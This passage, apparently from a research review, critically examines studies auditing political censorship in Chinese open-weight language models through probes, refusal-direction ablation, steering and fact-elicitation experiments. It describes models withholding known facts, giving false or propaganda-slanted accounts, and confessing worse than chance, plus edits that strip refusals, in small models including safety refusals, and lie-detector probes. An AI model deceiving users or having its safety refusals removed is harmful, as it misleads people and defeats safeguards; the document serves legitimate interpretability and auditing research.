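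The reasons models give for refusing can be just as unreliable. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length among other reasons. The page was long, but Dai and colleagues counted over 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 repeated longer pages. When they shortened pages it had called too long, it sometimes gave the same reason again.

Comparing the reasoning with the answer therefore reliably shows an auditor that something is missing, but not why. Editing the reasoning in a local copy of R1 would test the cause better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* edits reasoning by inserting errors and measures their effect on what the model writes next. To study censorship, the auditor could add facts about a sensitive event to R1's reasoning, or remove them, and generate many answers from each version. If the answers left the facts out either way, the restriction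 would be acting when R1 writes its answer.

### Where the reasoning is still visible

DeepSeek's chat service still displayed reasoning in November 2026, when AIthropology Lab saw some of it disappear from the screen. DeepSeek's API also appears to return reasoning. *DeepSeek 400*, an undated help page from Manifest, a company that routes requests to AI models, tells programmers to send DeepSeek's earlier reasoning back with each follow-up question, which they could do only if they had received it.

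When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it chose to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. A summary is of little use for this kind of audit because it may omit the same facts as the answer.

Auditors can always read an open-weight reasoning model's full output by running a local copy. They should also record which version they test. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), R1's May 2025 update was more guarded on sensitive questions than the original from four months earlier, so the February and March results may not apply to the update.

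## Probing and editing the internals of nine open-weight models

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes before it writes its first word, as well as its answers and reasoning. In March 2026 Frank examined these numbers in nine small open-weight models from five developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and, for comparison, Microsoft, to find out how a model gets from recognising a sensitive subject to censoring it.

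### Hidden states and directions

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which changes it. The list after a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually examine the last token of the prompt because the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's final hidden state.

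A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If prompts on sensitive subjects and other prompts form separate clusters in that space, the arrow from the other prompts to the sensitive ones gives a *direction*. Researchers usually find it by averaging the hidden states in each group and subtracting the average for the other prompts from the average for the sensitive ones. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts from a hidden state which group the prompt belongs to.

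Frank trained probes on 24 prompts about subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched controls. Each probe consists of one weight per dimension:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the 48 hidden states, one per row, and y holds the labels, 1 for sensitive and 0 for control. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the weights small. Frank set λ to 1.

### Why 100% accuracy means little

The probes classified all 48 prompts correctly in all nine models, at every layer Frank tested. This accuracy does not show that the models contain a detector for political danger, because probes on Qwen3-8B also scored 100% at telling food from technology. When Frank randomly shuffled the labels on the 48 political prompts, new probes still scored 100% from the third layer onward.

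The reason is that Frank scored these probes on the same prompts used to train them. A straight line can divide any three points into any two groups, as long as the points aren't in a row. It can't always divide four. If the points form a square and opposite corners belong together, no straight line will separate the groups. A flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points in any way, unless they happen to line up, so with 4,096 dimensions it can split up to 4,097 prompts. Frank had 48, so a perfect score was practically guaranteed, even for meaningless labels.

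A better test is to try the probe on a subject left out of its training. Frank sorted the prompts into six subjects (Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and Covid), trained each probe on five of them and tested it on the sixth. Across eight of the models, average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8%, for a distilled DeepSeek R1, to 100%, for three of the others. With shuffled labels, accuracy on prompts outside the training set fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, so the real labels had something in common across subjects.

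These scores are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. The score for GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, dropped from 94.8% to 78.8% when averaged over the middle and later layers. The test groups were also small. The group sizes listed in the paper add up to only 24 prompts, but its accuracies fit groups twice as large as listed, such as 16 prompts on Tiananmen and four on Hong Kong.

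A more serious problem is that the sensitive prompts were all about China and the controls were not. A probe that only detected references to China would also generalise from prompts about Tiananmen to prompts about Tibet. Harmless questions about Chinese food or geography would have made better controls.

The probes detected information about a prompt's subject, not censorship. They scored 99.0% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has no obvious reason to follow Chinese censorship rules. Frank also examined Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that was outside the main group of nine. Probes could pick out the sensitive prompts in Yi too, but it refused none of them in English. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model uses the information in its hidden state to decide how to answer.

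### Removing a direction

To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers can remove it and see whether the answers change. This is *ablation*. Frank's formula is

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the hidden state and h′ is the edited version. The direction v has length 1, and h·v measures how far the hidden state extends along it. The number α sets the strength of the edit.

For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 1, the edited state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with v is zero, so it has no component left along v. The rest of the hidden state is unchanged.

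On Qwen3-8B, however, Frank used α from 2 to 20. With α = 2, the formula reverses the component along v, from 2 to −2, instead of removing it. With α = 8, the example becomes (−7.6, −11.8), and its component along v is seven times as large as the original and in the opposite direction. Most of Qwen3-8B's refusals survived at α = 2, and all were gone at α = 8. At α = 20, the answers became less coherent. So the refusals disappeared after a strong push away from the sensitive prompts, which is a more drastic edit than "ablation" suggests.

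Frank compared the effects on four models. One human rater sorted the answers in the table below, and a second largely agreed on which were accurate and which were evasive. The "other three" are GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and the distilled R1. The safety direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

| Type of answer | Other three, unedited (32 answers) | Other three, political direction ablated (32) | Qwen3-8B, political direction ablated (96) | Qwen3-8B, safety direction ablated (48) |
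|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 47% | 53% | 1% | 0% |
| Partly factual | 16% | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| Wrong event, wrong date or generic filler | 16% | 13% | 72% | 8% |
| Evasive | 19% | 13% | 1% | 23% |

Frank concludes that ablation removed the censorship from the other three models and left their factual knowledge intact. Accurate or partly factual answers rose from 20 of 32 before the edit to 24 of 32 after it, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.4 for that difference. There was also little censorship to remove, since none of the three models refused any of the 32 English prompts in this set before editing, and one of them is Microsoft's. The result is consistent with a censorship policy stored separately from factual knowledge, but it would look much the same if the edit had done almost nothing.

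Qwen3-8B changed far more. It stopped refusing, but it replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. The paper describes 72% of the answers as containing wrong events or dates, but its breakdown shows that this figure includes generic filler. Wrong events made up 39% and wrong dates 20%, or about 58% together before rounding. Frank attributes the errors to Qwen3-8B storing its knowledge of these events along the same direction as the signal that they are sensitive, so removing the signal damages the knowledge.

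The edit could also have been too strong. The 96 answers came from the whole range of α, including values that pushed the hidden state far past zero, and 19% of them were garbled. A weaker edit might have left the facts unchanged.

Another experiment on the same model suggests that the facts can survive. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a program to break both models' hidden states down into many recurring features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. They named one of Qwen's exclusive features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Unedited, Qwen3-8B refused a question about Tiananmen. When they strengthened the feature, the model produced propaganda, and when they pushed it the other way, the model gave a more truthful answer. Over 30 prompts, an AI judge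 found that the answers stayed coherent while their agreement with the party's position rose and fell. The judge didn't check the facts, so the experiment doesn't directly refute Frank, but it makes it harder to believe that Qwen3-8B's censorship and knowledge are inseparable.

### Editing unrelated directions

Any large disturbance might stop a model from refusing, so Frank also ablated three directions unrelated to politics: sentiment, formality and a random one. Frank tried each at six layers in five models, making 18 edits per model. The last column of the table gives the largest change in the number of refusals that any of these edits produced.

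| Model | Refusals before editing | Largest change from an unrelated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 of 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 48 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 of 48 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3 of 48 | 4 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 2 of 48 | 2 |

According to the paper, ablating the political direction eliminated every refusal in all five models. The contrast with the unrelated directions is large enough to be convincing for Qwen3-8B, but not for Phi-4-mini or the distilled R1, where an unrelated direction changed at least as many answers as there were refusals to eliminate. The paper calls the change in Phi-4-mini a single flipped prompt, but the count went from three to seven.

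Even for Qwen3-8B, the result depends on how Frank built the direction. A direction based on Tiananmen alone cut refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100% to zero, while one based on all eight subjects in a broader set of prompts cut the model's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

Frank had also chosen α using four of the eight Tiananmen prompts later used to measure the effect. To fix this, Frank repeated the test with ten separate prompts. The unedited model answered all ten, so there were no refusals to eliminate, although Frank reports that ablation still eliminated them. At two of the six layers, the edited model refused one of the ten.

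A later experiment in *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives firmer support. Frank subtracted increasing multiples of the political direction from Qwen3-8B's hidden states, and refusals on the Tiananmen prompts fell steadily from 100% to zero. The automatic refusal labels agreed with human labels about 97% of the time. The restriction is narrow, since the unedited model refused 9 of 120 political prompts, and Tiananmen was the only one of 15 subjects it refused consistently (8 of 8).

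These refusals come from Qwen3-8B's weights, since Frank edited the model directly, without a company's filter around it. The edits also show that the refusals depend on something the model computes after it has processed the prompt and before it begins to answer. The evidence for this more precise location is strong for only one model and one subject.

### Refusals, steering and the 46-model screen

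The effect of ablation is easiest to measure on refusals, which are becoming rarer. In Frank's tests of successive Qwen models, refusals in Chinese fell to 0% while narrative steering reached the top of the five-point scale. An edit that only stops refusals would not reduce censorship in the newest of these models.

Models with similar probe scores also behaved very differently. Human reviewers read 128 answers in Chinese from four models and could give an answer more than one label. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from the distilled R1, but in none of those from GLM-4-9B, which was accurate 88% of the time. Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

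Refusals also depended on the language of the question. GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese. A model can learn this behaviour in training, so the same pattern on a hosted service would not by itself show that a filter was looking for Chinese keywords.

To see how common political censorship is, Frank sent 32 sensitive prompts and 32 Western counterparts to 46 models through OpenRouter and got usable results from 38. Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese questions 74 points more often than the Western ones, Amazon's Nova 38 points more and a model from the Chinese company Meituan 21 points more. Four others had gaps of 10 to 20 points, and 29 had smaller ones. Three of the eight models with gaps above 10 points came from outside China: Nova, Writer's Palmyra and the South Korean company Upstage's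 Solar. The paper's claim that no Western frontier model discriminated therefore needs at least one exception, and its own text makes one for Nova.

The figure for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with Frank's other tests, in which the model refused only four of 32 English prompts. The screen may have counted slanted answers as censorship, or the host that OpenRouter used may have added a filter or system prompt.

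An earlier round with eight prompts had given quite different results. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi-K2, for example, was 88 points in that round and 9 in the later one. Frank attributes such changes to noise in a small sample, but the choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation. A gap of 88 points means about seven extra refusals out of eight. If those eight prompts were among the 32, seven refusals would have produced a gap of 22 points even if Kimi-K2 had answered everything else. For the gap to fall to 9, the model must have answered some prompts it had refused before, or refused several of the Western ones. Random variation could cause that, and so could a change of host or filter between the two rounds. The error messages and the name of the host for each request would help distinguish these causes.

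### Human and AI judges

A comparison with a human rater suggests that the steering scores Frank got from Gemini may be too high. On the 96 answers from the three-model comparison, Gemini's labels matched the human's 87.5% of the time on whether an answer was made up, a refusal or neither. But Gemini labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and the human agreed on only 14 of them. The human rated about half of the other 29 as partly factual and another fifth as accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 also labelled more answers as evasive than the human did, 32% compared with 16%.

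The human raters also had trouble identifying evasion. On the 128 Chinese answers, two raters agreed perfectly about refusals and well about propaganda (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately about evasion (0.40). The high propaganda rate for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore based on human ratings that largely agreed, unlike the Qwen3.5 models' perfect steering scores.

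### Other researchers' censorship directions

Frank's direction separates subjects. Researchers can instead look for a direction that separates behaviours, by comparing the hidden states from prompts that a model refuses with those from prompts it answers. Cyberey and Evans did this in eight ordinary chat models. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a refusal and gave the clearest cases the most weight. They then edited the hidden states like this:

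h′ = h − (h's component along v) + λv*

The first step removes the component along the refusal direction v, measured from a neutral reference point. The second adds back λv*, where λ is a chosen amount and v* is v rescaled to the size typical of a definite refusal. With λ = 0 the models refused harmful requests about half the time, with λ = 1 they refused nearly everything, and with λ = −1 they refused very little. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on one set of harmful requests fell from 91% to 6%. This direction came from harmful and harmless instructions, so it doesn't show how a model censors politics.

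Cyberey and Evans also studied the 7B distilled R1, which tends to skip its reasoning on political prompts. They subtracted the probability of a single line break, which leads to reasoning, from the probability of a double line break, which skips it. They used the difference to find a second direction, which they call "thought suppression". Steering against this direction made the model reason again. At λ = −1, it listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship.

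They give examples of the effect on political answers but no success rate. In one, the model first defended the One China principle, then acknowledged that the question was complex at λ = −0.5, and recognised Taiwan as an independent nation at λ = −1.5. The last answer is also a political position, so a strong enough edit can apparently replace one slant with another. An answer that appears after editing therefore isn't necessarily what the model would have produced without its censorship training.

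García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, worked with a much larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Searching for stock phrases would have missed its propaganda, so they had an AI judge label the answers, and counted deflections and state-aligned accounts as refusals. They also refined the way of finding the direction:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference between the average hidden states of refused and answered prompts. Σ describes how much the hidden states of answered prompts vary, and λ is now a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If Δ is (1, 1) and the answered prompts have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the formula gives a direction of about (0.11, 1). The first component is small because a difference of 1 is unremarkable where answered prompts already vary that much.

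Pushing the model away from this direction at 16 layers cut its refusal rate on 340 political prompts from 92.35% to 23.82%. It still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, as before. Its score on a test of engineering knowledge dropped from 77% to 68%.

Those 340 prompts included some that the researchers considered harmful, such as incitement to insurrection, and they had suggested a refusal rate of 30% to 40% as a reasonable target. The edited model refused less often than that. The researchers didn't check whether the new answers were true, so the result shows that the edit can control what the judge counts as refusal, but not that it restores accurate answers.

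### Political and safety refusals

If censorship and ordinary safety training used the same direction, removing it would remove both kinds of refusal. Casademunt and colleagues consider the two similar enough that they tested Chinese models with the safety-refusal direction removed. Frank found the two directions almost at right angles in four of five models. When Frank ablated the safety direction in Qwen3-8B, 58% of the answers were still refusals or evasions, and none were fully accurate.

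García-Ferrero and colleagues found that their method affected safety refusals more in small models. It left the 80B model's safety refusals intact, but it cut refusals of harmful requests in two 4B Qwen models, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. They suggest that small models represent all refusals in much the same way. Frank's models were also small, yet most kept the political and safety directions separate. But the two studies measured different things. Frank's political direction separates sensitive subjects from others, and it can be at right angles to the safety direction even if politically sensitive and harmful prompts later lead to refusal by the same route.

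Estimates of these angles can also be unreliable. Frank measured a similarity of 0.83 between the two directions in Yi with eight pairs of safety prompts, but only 0.06 with 120 pairs. In GLM-4-9B, the similarity was 0.93 at an early layer with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another.

Frank also reports that the political direction differs from model to model, citing the fact that Qwen3-8B's direction had a similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4-9B's and didn't work when transferred. This is weak evidence because each model arranges its 4,096 dimensions in its own way during training, so even two models that represented a subject identically would have a similarity near zero. A fair comparison requires translating between the models first, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did. They found no counterpart in Llama to Qwen's "CCP alignment" feature.

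### Whether one direction is enough

García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that refusal is spread over many dimensions rather than concentrated in a single direction, because the ten largest coordinates of their direction make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. But a direction with many non-zero coordinates is still one direction, just as the arrow (0.6, 0.8) is a single arrow even though it uses both dimensions of a sheet of paper. Their edit moved the model along one direction per layer, and it worked fairly well.

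Testing several directions at once is a better way to find out how many are needed to control refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) built sets of one, two, three and five directions for two small models. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. Even five directions didn't reliably control refusals that the researchers produced by instructing the model to refuse.

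A hidden system prompt that forbids a subject is also an instruction to refuse. If the finding extends to political censorship, ablating a direction learned from trained refusals might not remove refusals caused by a prompt. Researchers could test this by giving an uncensored model a prompt that forbids discussing Tiananmen and comparing its hidden states with those of Qwen3-8B.

Adding a direction is a poor way to find out what normally causes a refusal, and removing one is more informative. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for 11 types of refusal and related behaviour, such as declining incomplete requests or ones beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions increased refusals of every kind by a similar amount. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models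 still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

Finding the direction also doesn't identify which parts of the model produce it. In the follow-up study, Frank disabled individual *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. Phi-4-mini had refused 33 harmful requests. It still refused 32 of them with the head that seemed to start the refusal disabled, and 8 with ten heads in different layers disabled. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a similar edit to a group of heads removed only one refusal in 30. An edit along one direction can still work well, because many components can add to that direction.

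A single direction is therefore often enough to switch refusals on or off, but it doesn't adequately explain censorship. Research on multiple directions and on attention heads has mostly concerned harmful requests, and nobody has shown that a single direction controls both refusals and approved accounts across many political subjects. The closest result is the "CCP alignment" feature, which was tested on 30 prompts with an AI judge.

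### Training stages and closed models

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer some evidence of when a model acquired its restriction, which none of these edits shows. They trained a related model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states on ordinary prompts. They then searched 518 groups of prompts, covering many subjects, for those on which the two models still differed. The difference on politically sensitive Chinese subjects was four to five standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. For an older 7B model from DeepSeek, it was less than two standard deviations above.

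The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 2 before and after post-training and found no such difference on Chinese politics. They conclude that the difference in Qwen comes from its post-training, but they call the signal modest and say they can't tell from it whether Alibaba intended the behaviour.

All of these methods require the weights, because an API returns text and sometimes token probabilities, but not hidden states. Outsiders therefore can't train a probe on ByteDance's Doubao or ablate a direction in Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The companies could run these experiments and publish the results, but nobody outside could repeat them. Most of this work has used open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and even the 80-billion-parameter Qwen that García-Ferrero and colleagues edited is less than an eighth the size of R1.

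## Telling withheld knowledge from missing knowledge in Qwen3

A local copy that gives a false account of the Tiananmen protests may be withholding the facts or may lack them. To find out which, Casademunt and colleagues tried in March 2026 to get true answers from two censored models without supplying any of the facts. They used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (Qwen3-VL-8B below), a smaller model that also accepts images.

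### How the researchers chose 90 questions

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama and Covid. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 (false) to 100 (correct). The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

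A refusal scored 50, so a question that Qwen3-32B refused every time averaged 50. A question with three false answers and two correct ones averaged 40 and ranked as worse. The test therefore favours questions that draw falsehoods over questions that draw refusals, and Qwen3-32B refused only about 6% of the time on the final set. The researchers preferred this because they expected that removing the model's refusal direction would easily solve a test made up of refusals.

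The results can't be used to estimate how often Qwen3 censors Chinese politics. GPT-5.2 wrote all 960 questions to provoke censorship, and the test contains roughly the worst tenth of them. The researchers also chose models partly for being censored. They dropped the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

A low score can also come from ordinary mistakes rather than censorship. One question asks when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled. A small model could easily get that wrong without any political training. The test has no matched control prompts about equally obscure people in other countries, which would have shown how many such mistakes to expect.

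### More than 1,500 facts

To build an answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and passed a check by Gemini 3 Flash. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. For a question about how people in China remember 4 June, the facts include candles and the image of the "Tank Man". A few entries are closer to opinions, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after an incident in a Hong Kong metro station.

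Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times under each method. Gemini classified each fact as stated, omitted or contradicted in each answer. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

This rule is lenient when an answer can omit a fact without contradicting it. If each answer has a 10% chance of mentioning candles and never denies them, the chance of at least one mention in ten answers is 65%. The rule is much stricter for a fact like a date, because every wrong guess contradicts the correct date.

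### From 26% to 73%

The methods involve changing how the conversation is formatted, putting example answers before the question, editing the model's internals, or *fine-tuning*, which is a short round of extra training. The fine-tuning data encouraged honesty in general and was unrelated to the censored subjects.

| Method | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B | Facts contradicted, Qwen3-VL-8B |
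|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Examples in context | 85.9% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Changed formatting (best version) | 85.1% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data | 77.3% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

The largest change was in Qwen3-VL-8B, where fine-tuning raised the share of recovered facts from about 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have had them. The facts also probably didn't come from text written by a Western model, because the methods generally worked better when the censored models wrote their own training examples.

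A model that writes longer answers will mention more facts, which could account for some of the 47-point increase. About half of the increase matches a fall in facts the model had never mentioned (from 29.8% to 6.6%). The other half matches a fall in facts it had contradicted, which length alone wouldn't explain.

Missing knowledge can explain even less of R1's failure to give the facts. The May 2025 version recovered 26% of them when asked normally, 87% with changed formatting and 92% with examples in context. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts, recovered 98%. The same two methods raised recovery from 41% to 92% and 87% on MiniMax-M2.5, a model from another Chinese developer, and from 40% to 81% and 67% on Qwen3.5-397B.

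The reason the methods work is less clear. Fine-tuning on an ordinary set of chat examples also made the Qwen models more truthful, and so did filling the context with unrelated chat. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods impair the model's ability to hide information instead of making it more honest. However, training on DeepSeek's answers to the same ordinary chat questions made the model less truthful.

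After fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20% of the facts and never mentioned 7%. The model may lack this knowledge, or the training may not have been enough to elicit it.

### Methods that failed

Several methods had no effect or made the results worse. Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation was the least successful change of format, lowering the share of recovered facts to 53.6% in Qwen3-32B and 18.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to be complete and accurate left its recovered facts almost unchanged but roughly doubled its refusals, from 18% to 35% of answers. Letting the models reason before answering made no significant difference.

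Adding random noise to the hidden states helped so little that the researchers left it out of their main results. They also broke the hidden states down into recurring features, much as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, to see whether the features would reveal facts missing from the text. Most of the features only reflected the words the model was processing.

An auditor who had tried only the truthfulness instruction on Qwen3-VL-8B could have concluded that the model lacked most of the facts, even though at least 73% of them were in its weights.

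### Asking a model to judge its own answers

A model that gives a false answer may still be able to recognise it as false. Casademunt and colleagues tested this in two ways. In "classification", they showed the model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. In "confession", they asked the model, right after it answered, whether its answer contained anything inaccurate or biased.

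They scored the results by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers that the model flagged and the share of truthful answers that it passed. Guessing gives 50%. In the classification test, Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and passed 91.7% of the truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3%.

| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B |
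|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, classification | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, confession | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Qwen3-VL-8B judged its own answers well only when they seemed to be someone else's. When asked to confess, it did worse than guessing, admitting to errors in 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones.

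The researchers tested only answers on which their measures of honesty agreed, so the accuracy on all answers would probably be lower.

Recognising a false answer also takes less knowledge than giving the true one. A model might flag the statement "the government has always protected Uyghur culture" because it reads like propaganda, without knowing anything about what happened in Xinjiang. The self-judgements are therefore weaker evidence that the models know the facts than the recovered facts are.

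### Probes trained on unrelated statements

The probe in the table learned from 306 pairs of short conversations, none of them about politics. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. The probe learns to tell the two apart using the model's hidden states.

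The researchers interpret the probe's success on censored answers as evidence that the models internally represent whether their statements are true. This may be too strong, because the statement is the same in both conversations, so the probe learns the effect of being told to deceive rather than the difference between true and false statements. On TruthfulQA, a general test of true and false answers, its AUC was 0.61 for Qwen3-32B and 0.53 for Qwen3-VL-8B, where 0.5 is chance. Since the probe barely distinguishes ordinary falsehoods from truths, it is probably detecting something else in the censored answers, such as evasiveness or an official tone. It also flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers.

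### Hiding the true answer among decoys

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) introduces Probe of Internal Recognition, a method for looking for the particular fact a model is hiding. The method is adapted from a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and measures which one produces the strongest reaction.

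The method presents a multiple-choice question and records the model's hidden state at the last token of each option. To find out what recognition looks like, it first uses questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

w = average of (x for the correct option − average x for the decoys)

Here x is the hidden state for an option, and w is the resulting direction. On a new question, each option j gets the score

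rⱼ = xⱼ · w

and the option with the highest score is taken as the one the model recognises. Suppose the four options score 0.2, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model chooses the third. The second option is the recognised one, and the gap of 1.3 between it and the model's choice suggests that the model is hiding its answer.

Dingeto instructed eight models from five families, including Qwen, to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Dingeto's method identified the correct answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models couldn't answer, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

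The method also distinguished hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. In a Gemma model trained to give wrong answers unless it saw a trigger, accuracy on the hidden answers was 0.85. After training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a Gemma model, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. The method can't tell removed knowledge from knowledge the model never had, but in a censorship audit that distinction matters less than whether the model has the fact at all.

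Dingeto tested the method on models that experimenters had told or trained to hide their answers to questions about general knowledge, science and hazardous subjects. The tests did not cover political censorship. To use the method on Qwen3, an auditor could find the direction w with ordinary questions and then apply it to political ones. This looks feasible because a direction found on one set of questions worked almost as well on others.

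The decoys would need to be as sensitive as the true option. If only the true option mentioned a massacre, a high score might reflect the option's sensitivity rather than the model's knowledge. The official account may also appear so often in a model's training data that the model treats it as the expected answer. The method also fails on models trained to evade it, as Dingeto showed by training one.

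### The same 90 questions in newer models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) is mostly about catching AI agents that sabotage their tasks, but one experiment tested probes on political censorship. It put the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues to five Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The researchers trained four kinds of probe on about 163,000 conversations, each labelled by whether the assistant says something false. In most, the falsehood is clear from the conversation itself, as when the assistant misreports what a tool returned. To test a political answer, they added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, then compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

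For every model with at least 9 billion parameters, all four probes had an AUC of 0.98 or more. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The models' preference for "Yes" or "No" was less reliable on Qwen3.5 (0.70 to 0.96) but essentially perfect on Kimi K3.

These figures cover only the answers that were easiest to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer for deception from 0 to 100, and the researchers used only those rated above 90 or below 10. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including most of those that mixed fact with slant.

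The honest answers also came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model. If those questions were milder than the rest, a probe that reacted to the subject's sensitivity would score well without detecting dishonesty. Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same question would remove this problem.

A probe with a high AUC can still fail at a fixed cut-off. With cut-offs set in advance on other data, two of the probes caught every deceptive answer from Kimi K3 without flagging an honest one, but the simplest probe caught only 17% of them.

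### Censored training text as a rival explanation

Chinese censors delete text, and state media add a lot of their own. A model trained on the resulting text could lack an answer or give a slanted one even if its developer never trained it to censor anything.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) looked for signs of this by comparing four Chinese models with five from elsewhere. Pan and Xu asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics through its API, in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

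Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which made up 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' answers and 6% to 10% of the others'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. They treat such answers as a sign of censorship, but a model that had never read about Liu could make the same mistake.

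They made two comparisons to test the rival explanation:

- **Language:** If censored Chinese text were the cause, the models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. They did, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models.
- **Sensitivity:** On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller. A general difference in culture, market or technical skill should have affected these questions too.

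The language comparison suggests that training text is not the whole explanation, but it is not decisive, because what a model learns in Chinese can affect its answers in English. The sensitivity comparison is weaker evidence, because censors remove text on the most sensitive subjects, so a model that lacked that text would also do worst on them.

The refusals are better evidence. A gap in the training text might lead to made-up answers or "I don't know", but it wouldn't obviously lead to refusals with a stock apology. Post-training or a filter is a more plausible cause, though researchers can't tell which using only APIs. Pan and Xu also caution that their data don't prove that Chinese regulation caused the differences. ChatGLM, which came out before the August 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four Chinese models, but its academic origins could also explain this.

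### What state media can do to a model

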